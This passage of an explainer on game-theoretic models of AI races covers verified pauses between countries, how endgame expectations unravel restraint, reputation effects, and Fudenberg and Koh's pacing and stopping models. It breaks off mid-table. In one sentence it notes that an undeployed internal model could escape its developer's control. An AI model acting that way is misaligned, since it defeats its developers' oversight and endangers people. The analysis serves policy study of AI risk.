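Gan derives the payoffs from assumed values for survival and strategic control, development costs, and the risk of catastrophe. That risk is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. The resulting payoffs are 3.2 for advancing while the other country pauses (T), 2.5 each if both pause (R), 1.0 each if both advance (P) and 0.6 for pausing while the other advances (S). Since P exceeds S, a country that discovers cheating does better by restarting its research than by waiting, so its threat to restart is credible.

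With these payoffs, deterring cheating requires mw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 for every unit of m. Neither country will give up more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556 discoveries per month. The critical window is therefore 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. After 18.9 months, the follower could catch up faster than that, and the monitoring needed to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than cooperation raises it.

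| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Discoveries per month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | no |

The monitoring in this table is enough to deter a government with these payoffs from cheating, but a government that cheated anyway would probably succeed. At the start of the pause, inspectors would have only a 32 percent chance of catching a secret program in time. Reducing the cheater's chance of success from 68 percent to 10 percent would require 0.19 discoveries per month from the start, more than three times the rate the countries are willing to pay for.

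### What moves the date

Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation considerably, through month 31.8, after which the planned 36-month pause would end before a secret program could catch up. If the cost doubles, the countries cannot sustain an agreement. Delays in responding shorten cooperation, which lasts through month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart after a discovery and through month 10.9 if it needs two. Cooperation also lasts only through month 10.9 if computing power doubles every three months instead of six.

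The countries can do better by agreeing to more than a pause. In the basic model, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. Gan considers an agreement that requires the follower to match the leader's safety research and lets inspectors verify this. In the model, matching cuts the risk of catastrophe over a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the assumed 10 percent risk raises R from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then gains more from cooperating and less from cheating, so the critical window falls to 5.44 months and cooperation lasts through month 25.5. The countries still benefit if inspecting safety research as well raises the cost of monitoring by less than 27 percent.

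The agreement is harder to sustain between countries that are more alike. A follower slows down as it gets closer to the leader if it relies on the leader's discoveries, but not if it relies on its own research. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader and is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months, so the agreement cannot start at the basic monitoring cost, though it could at half that cost. If the countries are equal in capability as well, the result depends on how large a cheater's lead must be to be decisive. If it must equal the first 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation lasts through month 12.4. If it need only equal the first six months, cooperation never starts.

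A similar deadline can arise between firms that only promise to keep human review. Suppose better AI raises the claims-handling firms' T by 3 every year while R and P stay at 10 and 4. For the incumbent with a ρ of 0.17, the longest response delay at which restraint is still worthwhile falls from 4.2 years today to 2.4 years after two years and 1.7 years after four. If rivals take 17 months to respond to a breach, restraint stops being worthwhile after about five and a half years, even though nobody has breached and nothing visible has changed. Firms that foresee this date may abandon restraint sooner, because the prospect of retaliation after it would not deter them.

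### How far to trust the dates

Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. The model starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering. It assumes that racing from there to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. These figures, like the six-month lag, come from the AI Futures Project's scenario. No evidence supports the values that governments put on survival and control, or the cost of monitoring. The critical window of 6.89 months depends entirely on these inputs.

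Doubling the length of the race to 36 months moves the date only from month 18.9 to 19.1. The window also shrinks in every variant that has one, because this requires only that computing power keep growing during the pause. Changing the payoffs makes much more difference. A race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe in the basic game and an 80 percent risk in the scenario. When Gan uses the scenario's risks, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than respond to a secret advance, so its threat to respond is not credible. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4.

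The model also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is a decisive gain in itself. In the calibration, a follower that cheats from the start while the leader waits out the full 36 months gets ahead, but the leader still finishes first after it restarts. If only finishing first matters, cheating this way would not benefit the follower, and the leader would have more time to respond than the model implies. The assumption is more plausible if a temporary lead has military uses.

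Gan analyzes each review date as a separate game with a final outcome, so the countries never weigh the value of renewing the agreement many times. Gan notes that repeated renewal could make cooperation easier, as the theory of repeated games suggests, and that false findings could make it harder. Even within the 18.9 months, racing remains an equilibrium, so an agreement that both countries could sustain may still never begin. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified pause by the United States and China, would last five years. The model can't reliably predict when Plan A would fail, but it gives negotiators a reason to tighten inspections every year, or to limit the growth of computing power as well as its use.

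## Allowing for an expected end to the competition

Gan's model has a deadline because a pause becomes harder to police over time. Restraint can also fail because competitors expect an endgame, a point after which rivals can no longer reward or punish one another. One developer might win decisively, two might merge, or a government might take over the industry. Competitors who expect an endgame have less reason to fear retaliation for a breach before it, so the expectation alone can end restraint years earlier. How much earlier depends on what competitors know about when the endgame will come and how quickly they notice a breach.

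### A known last day

If the two claims-handling firms know which quarter is the last, both breach in it. Neither then has a reason to hold back in the quarter before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier quarter back to the first. Threats that a firm wouldn't carry out don't help either. Nash equilibrium allows such threats, but as Neyman notes in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, the players still breach in every round of a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds.

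The detection delay sets the point from which restraint unravels. Suppose both firms know that the contest will end in τ years and that each needs L years to notice and answer a breach. To keep things simple, ignore discounting. If A breaches today, it gains T − R a year for L years and then loses R − P a year until the end. Restraint to the end is at least as good when

(R − P)(τ − L) ≥ (T − R)L, or τ ≥ L(T − P)/(R − P).

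For the two firms, restraint to the end beats an immediate breach only while at least 2L remains, where L is the time a rival takes to respond. If L is 17 months, as in the example of annual renewals, at least 34 months must remain.

A does best to breach exactly L before the end, because B's response would then come too late to hurt A. B can work this out, so if A is going to breach 17 months before the end, B does best to breach 17 months before that, and A then has a reason to move earlier again. Each step moves the breach earlier by one detection delay. Reaching the start of a ten-year contest takes about seven steps if the delay is 17 months, and 40 if it is three months. Perfectly rational players would take all 40 steps, but real managers may stop after a few, so fast detection can preserve restraint for longer even when everyone knows the end date.

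The argument also assumes that the players keep believing one another to be rational whatever happens. If A has restrained for five years when the theory predicted a breach, B may reasonably doubt the theory. Sobel (1993), in *Backward-Induction Arguments*, defends the reasoning for ideally rational players who would keep their assumptions after such surprises, but stresses that it has limited implications for ordinary players.

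### When the date is uncertain

Competitors rarely know exactly when a contest will end. The table compares a known date with three kinds of uncertainty.

| What both firms expect | Can restraint last? | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A known last day | Not between perfectly rational firms | Each firm knows the date, knows that the other knows it, and so on without limit |
| An unknown date before a latest possible one | Not if the latest date is common knowledge, but possibly otherwise | How much each firm knows about what the other knows |
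| The same chance of ending every year | Yes, if the firms are patient enough | The yearly chance, which adds to ρ |
| A chance of ending that keeps rising | Sometimes | How fast the chance rises, and whether the firms can restrain by small amounts |

A latest possible end date can undermine restraint as much as a known end date. Suppose the contest could end in any quarter, but a law will close the market at the end of 2040. Restraint then unravels from the last quarter of 2040, just as it does from a known last round. This requires the date to be common knowledge: both firms know it, both know that both know it, and so on without limit. Everyone can agree that no market lasts a thousand years, but it is much harder to name a year by which both firms are certain the contest will be over, and certain that the other is certain.

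Very small gaps in common knowledge are enough to make cooperation possible. Neyman's *Cooperation in repeated games* (1999) considers players who always know the number of rounds to within a fixed margin, and who know it exactly with probability 1 − ε. When they know it exactly, each also knows that the other knows, and so on for εT levels, where T is here the number of rounds. With 40 quarters and an ε of 5 percent, there are two levels, so both know the number and both know that both know it. A folk theorem then holds for finite games too, although joint breach remains an equilibrium.

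*Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) studies partners who each know privately when they will leave. The game ends when the first one leaves. Suppose that working lowers a partner's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If the exit dates are unrelated, the partners can cooperate until the last period as long as the chance that both stay for another period is at least one half. A partner who will leave after the next period still works now, because the other doesn't know this and will work in that final period only if their partner works now.

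Cooperation is harder when the partners are likely to share an exit date. In this example, simple trigger strategies stop working once the probability of a shared date reaches one third. Salmi shows that cooperation is still possible at any probability below 1. The partners cooperate for a long time and then begin to shirk at random as their own exit dates approach. When the chance of ending in any one period is small, they earn almost as much on average as they would with full cooperation.

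*Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012) created a gap of this kind. The experimenters told one player in each pair the true number of rounds and the other a number five lower, so a player told 20 did not know whether the game would last 20 rounds or 25. Joint defection and cooperation until the second-last round were both equilibria, and many players cooperated.

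An announcement can therefore do more harm than private knowledge of the same fact. If an AI developer quietly expects to sell itself in two years, it has a reason, until then, to keep acting as though it will stay in the competition. If it announces the date, its rivals can reason backwards from it. A public target for automating AI research could have a similar but weaker effect, because rivals may expect the company to miss it.

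### A hazard that rises

A constant yearly chance that the competition ends adds to ρ, as the rate of breakthroughs did earlier. But that chance may rise as AI improves.

Benoît and Krishna give an example in which the chance of reaching another round starts near certainty and falls towards one half. Joint restraint earns each player 2, joint breach 0, breaching alone 5 and restraining alone −3. The critical discount factor is 3/5. The chance of continuing eventually falls below this, so restraint unravels from that point back to the start, even though the game has no last round. If breaching alone earns 4 instead, the critical discount factor is 1/2. The chance of continuing never falls below that, so restraint can last. An analyst therefore needs to consider how high the hazard will eventually go, as well as its current level.

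If the chance of continuing falls to zero, restraint always unravels in games with a limited number of possible moves and only one stage-game equilibrium. But firms that can choose how much to review can sustain a little restraint even when another round is unlikely. In Lockwood and Thomas's example, each firm's payoff is its rival's level of restraint minus half the square of its own. Suppose the payoffs are the same but both firms can change their levels at any time. A firm that drops a restraint of x gains x²/2 now but loses its rival's x in later rounds, and x²/2 is much smaller than x when x is small. With a constant 10 percent chance of another round, the firms can sustain a restraint of 0.2, a fifth of the level that would be best for both.

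Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, find the condition under which some restraint survives while the chance of continuing falls to zero. If δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the chances of continuing after each round, the infinite sum

(ln δ₁)/2 + (ln δ₂)/4 + (ln δ₃)/8 + …

must not fall to minus infinity. This is an easy condition to meet. The chance can be one half after the first round, a quarter after the second and an eighth after the third, and the sum is still finite. A known last round fails the test, because δ is zero there and its logarithm is minus infinity.

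The result requires smooth payoffs, so it does not cover the frictionless layoff model, in which even a small breach gains a firm as much per task as a large one. It also assumes that rivals see every breach. But the firms would be relying on small amounts of restraint, so breaches would be small too, and small breaches are the hardest to see, as in the example of settlement times.

### Doubt about the rival's motives

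Restraint can survive even a known last round if a firm is unsure what kind of rival it has. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, suppose that one player thinks there is a small probability, q, that the other can only play tit-for-tat. In the case of the two firms, B thinks that A may be committed to human review and would drop it only in response to a breach by B.

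An opportunistic A has good reason to imitate a committed one. If A breaches first, B learns that A is an opportunist, and both breach until the end. If A keeps restraining, B keeps restraining too, because either kind of A would retaliate against a breach. In the paper's model, which has no discounting, an opportunistic A imitates tit-for-tat whenever the number of rounds left exceeds

2 + [2(T − P) + 4(P − S)]/[q(R − P)].

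For the two firms, the limit is 2 + 5.33/q quarters before the end, where q is the chance B assigns to A being committed. If B puts that chance at 50 percent, A plays tit-for-tat until at most 13 quarters remain. At 10 percent, the limit is 55 quarters, or about 14 years. The limit does not depend on how long the contest lasts, so a longer contest adds only rounds in which A does not breach first. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are loose, and restraint may last much longer than the bounds guarantee.

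The guarantee is worth little if detection is slow, because 13 rounds take about 18 years when each lasts 17 months instead of three. A reputation for restraint is also useful only if rivals would notice its loss.

B doesn't even have to believe that A might be committed. Kreps and colleagues show that if B knows A is an opportunist but A is unsure whether B knows, A still pretends to be committed and B pretends to believe it, because both benefit.

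Other doubts are less helpful. In a second model, each player thinks the other may prefer joint cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, as a developer might if its founders cared about safety for its own sake. Some equilibria then have cooperation until the last few rounds, but others have none, and cooperation requires both players to have the doubt. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that suitable doubts can support almost any outcome in a long finite game, including outcomes much worse than joint restraint. Benoît and Krishna strengthened this result, showing that a single kind of doubt, arising only near the end, can support all these outcomes. A developer's reputation therefore helps only if rivals think it may be willing to show restraint as long as they do.

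Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation argument in ten-round games. They varied whether players could build a reputation and how likely players thought their opponent was to be irrational or altruistic. The players' responses to these changes strongly supported the argument.

### Something left to lose at the end

Unravelling also depends on the last round having only one possible outcome. Benoît and Krishna (1985) proved in *Finitely Repeated Games* that, under weak conditions, the folk theorem holds for finitely repeated games that are long enough. The main condition is that the stage game has more than one equilibrium and each player prefers some of them to others. The prisoner's dilemma fails this condition, but a contest may meet it if the competitors still deal with each other afterwards.

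Suppose the two firms can sign a licensing agreement worth 8 to each after the last quarter. Both signing and both refusing are equilibria, because neither firm can sign alone. Each can therefore threaten to refuse if the other has breached. A firm that breaches in the last quarter gains 6 but loses the 8 from the agreement, so restraint holds to the end. If detection takes 17 months, however, a firm can breach for almost six quarters and gain 34 before its rival notices. The agreement would then have to be worth more than 34 to each firm, and the firms would have to inspect each other before signing.

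Benoît and Krishna's later synthesis treats any repeated game as a finite one followed by an unspecified final stage. A large enough threat in that stage prevents unravelling in the last rounds, and threats within the game deter deviation in earlier ones. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, relaxed the requirement that every player care which equilibrium follows. If only one player cares at first, the others can use that player's stake to get it to reward or punish another player.

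People who leave at different times can also discipline one another. Benoît and Krishna adapt a result from work on overlapping generations, in which each player has a limited career but the group goes on forever. Older members receive especially good treatment in their last periods unless they have cheated. Firms do something similar when they pay managers a deferred bonus that they can withhold if a breach comes to light. This offsets some of the impatience that short tenure gives managers.

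Restraint may also change what firms want. In *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, Milchtaich and Weiss (2002) consider players who find defection less attractive the longer they cooperate. An insurer's supplier that has kept its adjusters for ten years might have learned to use them to catch expensive errors, and would then lose money by dismissing them. Firms would then maintain restraint in the late rounds without any threat, and rivals could punish an early breach by abandoning restraint before it becomes self-sustaining.

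Finally, the gain from a late breach may be too small to motivate one. Over ten years of restraint, each of the two firms earns 400, and breaching in the last quarter adds 6, or 1.5 percent. Managers content to come within 2 percent of the best result would not breach. Benoît and Krishna note the objection that a gain that is small compared with the whole contest can be large compared with what remains of it. In the last quarter, the extra 6 is 60 percent of the 10 that restraint would earn.

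### A race with a prize at the end

The models so far assume that the contest merely stops, but an AI race may end in a large prize. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who need W steps to reach supremacy in some area of AI. At each step they can follow safety procedures or skip them. Skipping them costs nothing and makes developers faster. The main results use the following values.

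| Parameter | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| W | Development steps needed | 100 (near) or 1,000,000 (distant) |
| B | Prize for finishing first | 10,000 |
| b | Market income shared at each step | 4 |
| c | Cost of safety per step | 1 |
| s | Speed without safety, relative to 1 with it | 1.5 |
| Z | Number of developers in the population | 100 |
| β | How strongly developers copy successful ones | 0.1 |

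The developers meet in pairs and use one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or tit-for-tat. Those who do badly tend to copy those who do well. An unsafe developer risks a disaster that wipes out its own gains. The probability of this disaster is p if the developer never follows the safety procedures. Outsiders may also discover its unsafe work, in which case it loses that step's income.

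When supremacy is near, the prize is worth 100 a step, which far exceeds the market income. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if p is above 1 − 1/s, or 0.33, but safe strategies spread only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78. Between those values, unsafe development takes over, although everyone would do better without it. With five developers in each race, the upper limit rises to 0.94, because one unsafe developer is enough to win the race.

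Tit-for-tat doesn't help in the near case. With p at 0.6, and ignoring the small market income, two safe developers earn about 50 a step each, and two unsafe ones about 30. An unsafe developer earns about 60 against a safe one. It earns the same against a rival that retaliates after the first step, because the rival never makes up the lost ground and the winner takes the whole prize.

When supremacy is distant, the prize adds only 0.01 per step, so the outcome depends mainly on market income. If outsiders never discover unsafe work, developers that are always safe hold their own against unsafe ones only if p is above about 0.64. Tit-for-tat needs p to be above only 0.25, because it loses one step and then denies its rival any further advantage. But when p is below 0.5, two unsafe developers would earn more than two safe ones, so between 0.25 and 0.5 tit-for-tat sustains caution that leaves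 the developers worse off.

An earlier version of the paper, *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, shows the contrast with slightly different settings. With a p of 0.75, the population spends 81 percent of the time in unsafe development when supremacy is near and between 13 and 20 percent when it is distant. The earlier version also suggests that advertising general AI as imminent could speed up the race and reduce precautions.

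This mechanism differs from unravelling. The developers copy successful strategies and never reason back from the end, and no strategy in the model waits until the last step to breach. Safety fails because an early breach secures the whole prize, so it could fail even if nobody knew when the race would end. A penalty that takes effect during the race can still help. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), developers can agree to be safe and then slow down anyone who breaks the agreement, which improves safety even when supremacy is near.

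### People who know the last round

Experiments with a fixed last round show that people restrain themselves for much longer than backward induction predicts. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018) reanalyzed earlier experiments and ran a new one with games of four or eight rounds and two sets of payoffs. Backward induction predicts that players will defect immediately in every version, but the payoffs and the number of rounds strongly affected how much people cooperated at first. With experience, players came to cooperate until a certain round and then defect. That round moved earlier as they played more games, so cooperation did unravel, but slowly.

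Unravelling may also stop. In *Resilient Cooperators Stabilize Long-Run Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Mao and colleagues had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over 20 consecutive weekdays. The first defection came in an earlier round each day for several days, and its timing stabilized after about a week. Roughly 40 percent of the players kept cooperating until somebody defected against them, even though this cost them money. In a learning model fitted to the data, a large enough minority of such players could stop unravelling permanently.

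How a repeated game ends may affect cooperation less than theory suggests. *The Impact of the Termination Rule on Cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma Experiment* (Normann and Wallace, 2012) compares a known end, an unknown end and two random endings, one likely to come soon and one not. Average cooperation did not differ significantly across the four, but the ending affected how cooperation changed over time and what players did in the last rounds.

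The players learned to breach earlier by repeating the endgame. AI developers will go through any decisive endgame at most once, so they cannot learn this way, which favors restraint. But they employ people whose job is to think several moves ahead, and they have far more to gain from a late breach than a participant in an experiment.

### From forecasts to a yearly hazard

To apply any of this to AI, an analyst needs to know how soon competitors expect an endgame. Expert surveys disagree widely about when AI will reach such a point, as Han and colleagues note, so a range is more honest than a single date. As with a start-up's exit hazard, a probability p of an endgame within t years becomes an average yearly hazard of

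κ = −ln(1 − p)/t.

The table gives the longest detection delay that restraint can survive when the critical discount factor is 0.5. It covers the incumbent run for its owners and the start-up with two years' cash, with κ added to each one's ρ. The last row uses the 18-month race from Gan's model, and would apply only once developers believed that AI could automate machine learning engineering.

| Expected endgame | κ per year | Incumbent | Start-up |
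|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 months | 18 months |
| Even odds within 25 years | 0.03 | 43 months | 17 months |
| Even odds within 5 years | 0.14 | 27 months | 14 months |
| Even odds within 2 years | 0.35 | 16 months | 10 months |
| An average wait of 18 months | 0.67 | 10 months | 7 months |

If rivals need 17 months to respond, the start-up can barely sustain restraint even when the endgame is decades away, and the incumbent stops restraining itself once it sees an even chance that the endgame will arrive within two years. If rivals need three months, both firms can sustain restraint in every case in the table.

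A company's own target needs the same conversion. Suppose a developer plans to automate its research within 18 months. Then κ is 0.19 if its rivals think it has a one in four chance of succeeding, and 0.46 if they think it has an even chance.

A forecast with several dates may also imply a rising hazard. Someone who gives a 30 percent chance within one year and 60 percent within two is assuming a hazard of 0.36 in the first year and 0.56 in the second. Averaging the two hazards would make restraint look safer in the second year than it is. If firms expect the hazard to keep rising, they should consider whether it will eventually rule out restraint, because restraint could then unravel backward from that date.

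### Would the end be final?

Automating AI research ends the repeated game only if the other developers can no longer reward or punish the developer that achieves it. If they still can, the game continues with different payoffs, and the earlier calculation for a lasting advantage fits better than a chance that the game ends.

Han and colleagues' model can be used to estimate how much of the prize a winner must keep for a breach to be worthwhile. With a p of 0.6, an unsafe developer earns about 60 per step against a rival that retaliates, compared with 50 from joint safety. Suppose that retaliation could win the rival a share z of the prize, so that the breach earns 60(1 − z). This is less than 50 if z is above one sixth. With a p of 0.4 the breach is more tempting, and z would have to be above 0.44. A winner that has to share even part of the market may therefore gain too little to justify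 the breach.

Whether rivals could take such a share depends partly on how the leader's advantage grows. A follower that never overtakes the leader, as can happen in Gan's model, may still win back customers. Rivals may also be able to punish the leader by suing it, hiring away its researchers, or refusing to share computing power it needs. A government could inspect the leader's records after the race and penalize unsafe work. The endgame would be final only if the leader were beyond the reach of all these penalties, including those from its own government. This is a much stronger claim than that the leader would have the best model.

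Competitors act on their beliefs about whether a milestone will end the competition, so an analyst should estimate those beliefs as well as the facts. For example, managers might see even odds of automated research within two years. If they are certain it would end the competition, κ is 0.35 and the incumbent's longest delay is 16 months. If they give it only a one in three chance of doing so, κ falls to 0.12 and the longest delay rises to 29 months. The remaining two thirds of the hazard still matters, because a milestone that doesn't end the competition can leave the leader with an advantage that outlasts retaliation.

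## Allowing for a disaster that would hit every competitor

In the calculations so far, a breach hurts the firm that commits it only if its rivals retaliate. But delegation can also harm the whole market at once. If AI systems wrongly refused thousands of claims, a legislature might ban automated claims handling, which would hurt careful and careless suppliers alike. At the extreme, AI developers might lose control of their systems, causing a disaster that ended every firm's profits and did much other harm.

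An endgame that comes whatever the firms do weakens restraint, but a disaster caused by delegation strengthens it, because a breach makes the disaster more likely. Suppose that in every quarter in which either claims-handling firm has dropped its review, there is a 10 percent chance of a ban that would end both firms' profits. Joint restraint is still worth 10/(1 − δ) to firm A. A breach is worth 16 + 4d/(1 − d), where d is 0.9δ, because A earns later profits only if no ban has arrived. The critical discount factor falls from 0.50 to 0.47, or to 0.44 if the chance of a ban is 30 percent.

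A shared danger has little effect here because retaliation already makes a breach costly. It matters more when both firms would profit from racing each other, since the threat of a race would then deter neither.

### Keeping pace with safety

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race of this kind between two AI firms. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.

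The frontier is the capability level of the more capable firm. There is no danger while it is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits occurs at a hazard rate λ, which may increase as the frontier moves further above the threshold. Pacing means developing at speed g along the threshold. If human review is what keeps a developer to that speed, racing is a breach.

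A firm with capability A₁ whose rival has capability A₂ earns profit at the rate

e^(αA₁ − βA₂), where α > β > 0.

A firm's own progress raises its profit at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the rate β. When both race, each firm's profit grows at the rate α − β. Without the risk of disaster, both would gain from racing and have no reason to hold back.

Suppose both firms start at the threshold and the hazard above it is constant. Let ρ be their discount rate, which here leaves out the risk of disaster. For each unit of current profit, the future is worth

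- 1/(ρ − g(α − β)) if both firms pace forever, and
- 1/(ρ − (α − β) + λ) if both race forever.

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). If λ is below this cutoff, no equilibrium keeps both firms pacing forever, because either firm can guarantee itself at least what it would get if both raced by racing alone.

The cutoff is higher for a leader whose rival will race whatever the leader does. Pacing briefly slows the leader's capability growth by 1 − g, which lowers its profit growth by (1 − g)α, and avoids a hazard of λ. Pacing without the rival is therefore worthwhile when λ > (1 − g)α. This cutoff exceeds the one for pacing together by (1 − g)β because, when both firms pace, each also loses less profit to the other's progress.

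| Hazard | Equilibria | Range when α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 1 |

In these equilibria the firms' choices depend only on the two capabilities and the threshold, and not on who breached in the past.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with the values in the table and a ρ of 3. The hazard rises in proportion to the frontier's distance above the threshold. They convert it into an effective hazard of 0.9, the constant hazard at which racing forever would be worth the same. Joint pacing is then worth 0.4 and joint racing 1/2.9, or about 0.3448.

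Suppose one firm is at the threshold and the other is 0.1 behind, racing to catch up. If the leader paces, the follower draws level after 0.2 units of time. If the follower then keeps racing, the leader does best to race too, and its total payoff is 0.3396. It would have earned 0.3448 by racing from the start, so it never paces against this rival. But if the follower would pace after catching up, the leader earns 0.370 by pacing. The leader risks losing 0.005 to gain 0.025, so it should pace if it thinks the follower is more than 17 percent likely to join it.

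Pacing also depends on where the firms start. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, a pause means giving up a great deal of growth, and the danger continues until safety catches up, so the leader does better to keep racing. Two firms could therefore sustain pacing if they began early but not if they began a few years later, even with the same profits and patience.

### When patience matters

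The discount rate appears in neither cutoff because it enters the values of pacing and racing in the same way and so cancels in the comparison. With a constant hazard, racing adds both growth and danger at steady rates from the start, so giving more weight to later years favors neither strategy.

This changes if the danger grows as the frontier gets further ahead of safety. The profits from racing then come early and most of the danger comes later, so an impatient firm gives the danger less weight. The next table varies ρ in Fudenberg and Koh's example and keeps everything else the same.

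| ρ | Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.26 | Pacing only |
| 3 | 0.90 | Racing and pacing |
| 6 | 0.53 | Racing and pacing |
| 7 | 0.47 | Racing only |

Fudenberg and Koh also show that a grim trigger with racing as the punishment can sustain pacing under more general profit functions, as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. Under that limit, the trigger works exactly when each firm prefers joint pacing to joint racing at every capability level the firms will reach. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a racing rival at such hazards.

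Unlike the earlier grim-trigger condition, this one has no temptation payoff, because the firms see each other's speed continuously and a firm that deviates gains nothing before its rival responds. This corresponds to a detection delay of zero in the earlier formula.

### How long a firm can hide its progress

In a second version, rivals see a model only when its developer deploys it, after a lag L. An undeployed model earns no profit and causes no danger. A firm can then race in secret for L units of time and keep part of its lead after its rival responds. With a constant hazard, the longest lag that pacing can survive has the same form as the earlier delay formula:

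L* = ln[(T − P)/(T − R)]/q, where q = ρ − α + βg + λ.

Here R is the value of joint pacing, P is the value of joint racing, and T is the value of racing against a rival that never responds, which equals 1/q. In the example, T is 0.417, R is 0.4 and P is 0.345, so L* is 0.61.

The model has no fixed unit of time. If one unit is six years, a ρ of 3 becomes 0.5 per year and a hazard of 0.9 becomes 0.15 per year.

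| Hazard per year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.083 | none |
| 0.10 | 6 months |
| 0.125 | 19 months |
| 0.15 | 44 months |
| 0.167 or more | any lag |

The firms can tolerate a longer lag when the danger is greater, because secret racing brings less profit before disaster strikes. But joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the testing organization METR, track models before deployment. They assume that undeployed models are harmless, which may not hold for AI, since an internal model could also escape its developer's control. This risk would make secret racing less attractive to a firm, but it would also expose the firm's rival to a danger the rival could not see.

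The equilibrium firms like best may not be the safest. When ρ + λ is below α and the hazard lies between the cutoffs, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing above the threshold. Each tolerates the other's risky turn because its own will follow, and both earn more than they would by pacing. Outsiders who share the danger but not the profits might reasonably prefer that the firms cooperated less.

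### Stopping for good

A firm in that model can pause and resume at any time. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), published two months earlier, Fudenberg and Koh instead assume that each firm advances at full speed until it stops, after which it can never restart. In their model, the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so it ends once both firms have stopped.

A firm prefers to continue while further development raises its profit at a faster rate than the hazard. The frontier must therefore reach at least the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never started developing, and it goes no further than the point where a firm would stop if its rival were level with it and had just stopped.

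The upper bound holds because each firm can see when the other stops. If one firm stops at that point, the other has no reason to go on alone and stops too. Either firm can therefore end the race there, and neither gains by letting it continue.

Development that stops at the upper bound may still be very dangerous. In one of their examples, development raises profit at a rate of 0.3 even if market shares never change, and a lead also wins market share. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4, and competing for market share adds 0.5 to the incentive when the firms are level. The frontier then advances at least 1.9 units and at most 3.5. The probability that disaster has struck is 44 percent by the time the frontier reaches the lower bound and 78 percent by the time it reaches the upper bound. If the firms did not compete for market share, they would stop after one unit,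 with a 22 percent probability of disaster.

A further example adds a delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. It uses the same exponential profits, with α = 0.5, β = 0.25, a constant hazard of 1 and ρ = 0.1. The danger is so great that each firm wants to stop immediately if the other does too. Stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, and racing forever is worth 1.18. A firm that stops while its rival never does gets 0.74.

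When the average delay exceeds (λ − α + β)/(ρα), or 15 units of time, racing forever is an equilibrium, although the firms could also stop together. With shorter delays, every equilibrium ends in a stop. Each firm would still rather stop second, because it gains ground until news of its rival's stop arrives, so the race may continue for a while. The expected overrun shrinks in proportion to the delay.

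### Why faster detection can hurt

These results assume that each firm knows the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival might be a "crazy" type that never stops, such as a firm whose managers dismiss the danger. Kreps and colleagues found that a small chance that a rival is committed to tit-for-tat could support cooperation. Here the rival might instead be committed to racing, and that possibility makes cooperation harder.

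Let trust be the probability that each firm assigns to the other being rational. The firms can stop in two ways. They can stop together on a known date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when it finds out. With an average delay of two units in the same example, the outcome depends on trust as follows:

- Below 8.7 percent, every equilibrium is a race that continues until disaster.
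- Between 8.7 and 17 percent, rational firms may stop together or race forever.
- Above 17 percent, a firm gains by stopping first if it expects its rational rival to keep racing until it learns of the stop, so racing forever is no longer certain in any equilibrium.

These percentages are low because racing is so much worse than a joint stop in this example. With less at stake, the firms would need more trust.

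Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival follows sooner. But a firm also loses less by ignoring the agreed date and waiting for proof that the rival has stopped. The table shows both effects when trust is 8.3 percent. The first four rows give a firm's expected payoff, and the payoff from stopping first assumes that a rational rival follows once it learns of the stop.

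| | Average delay 3.3 | Average delay 1 | Average delay 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on the agreed date | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
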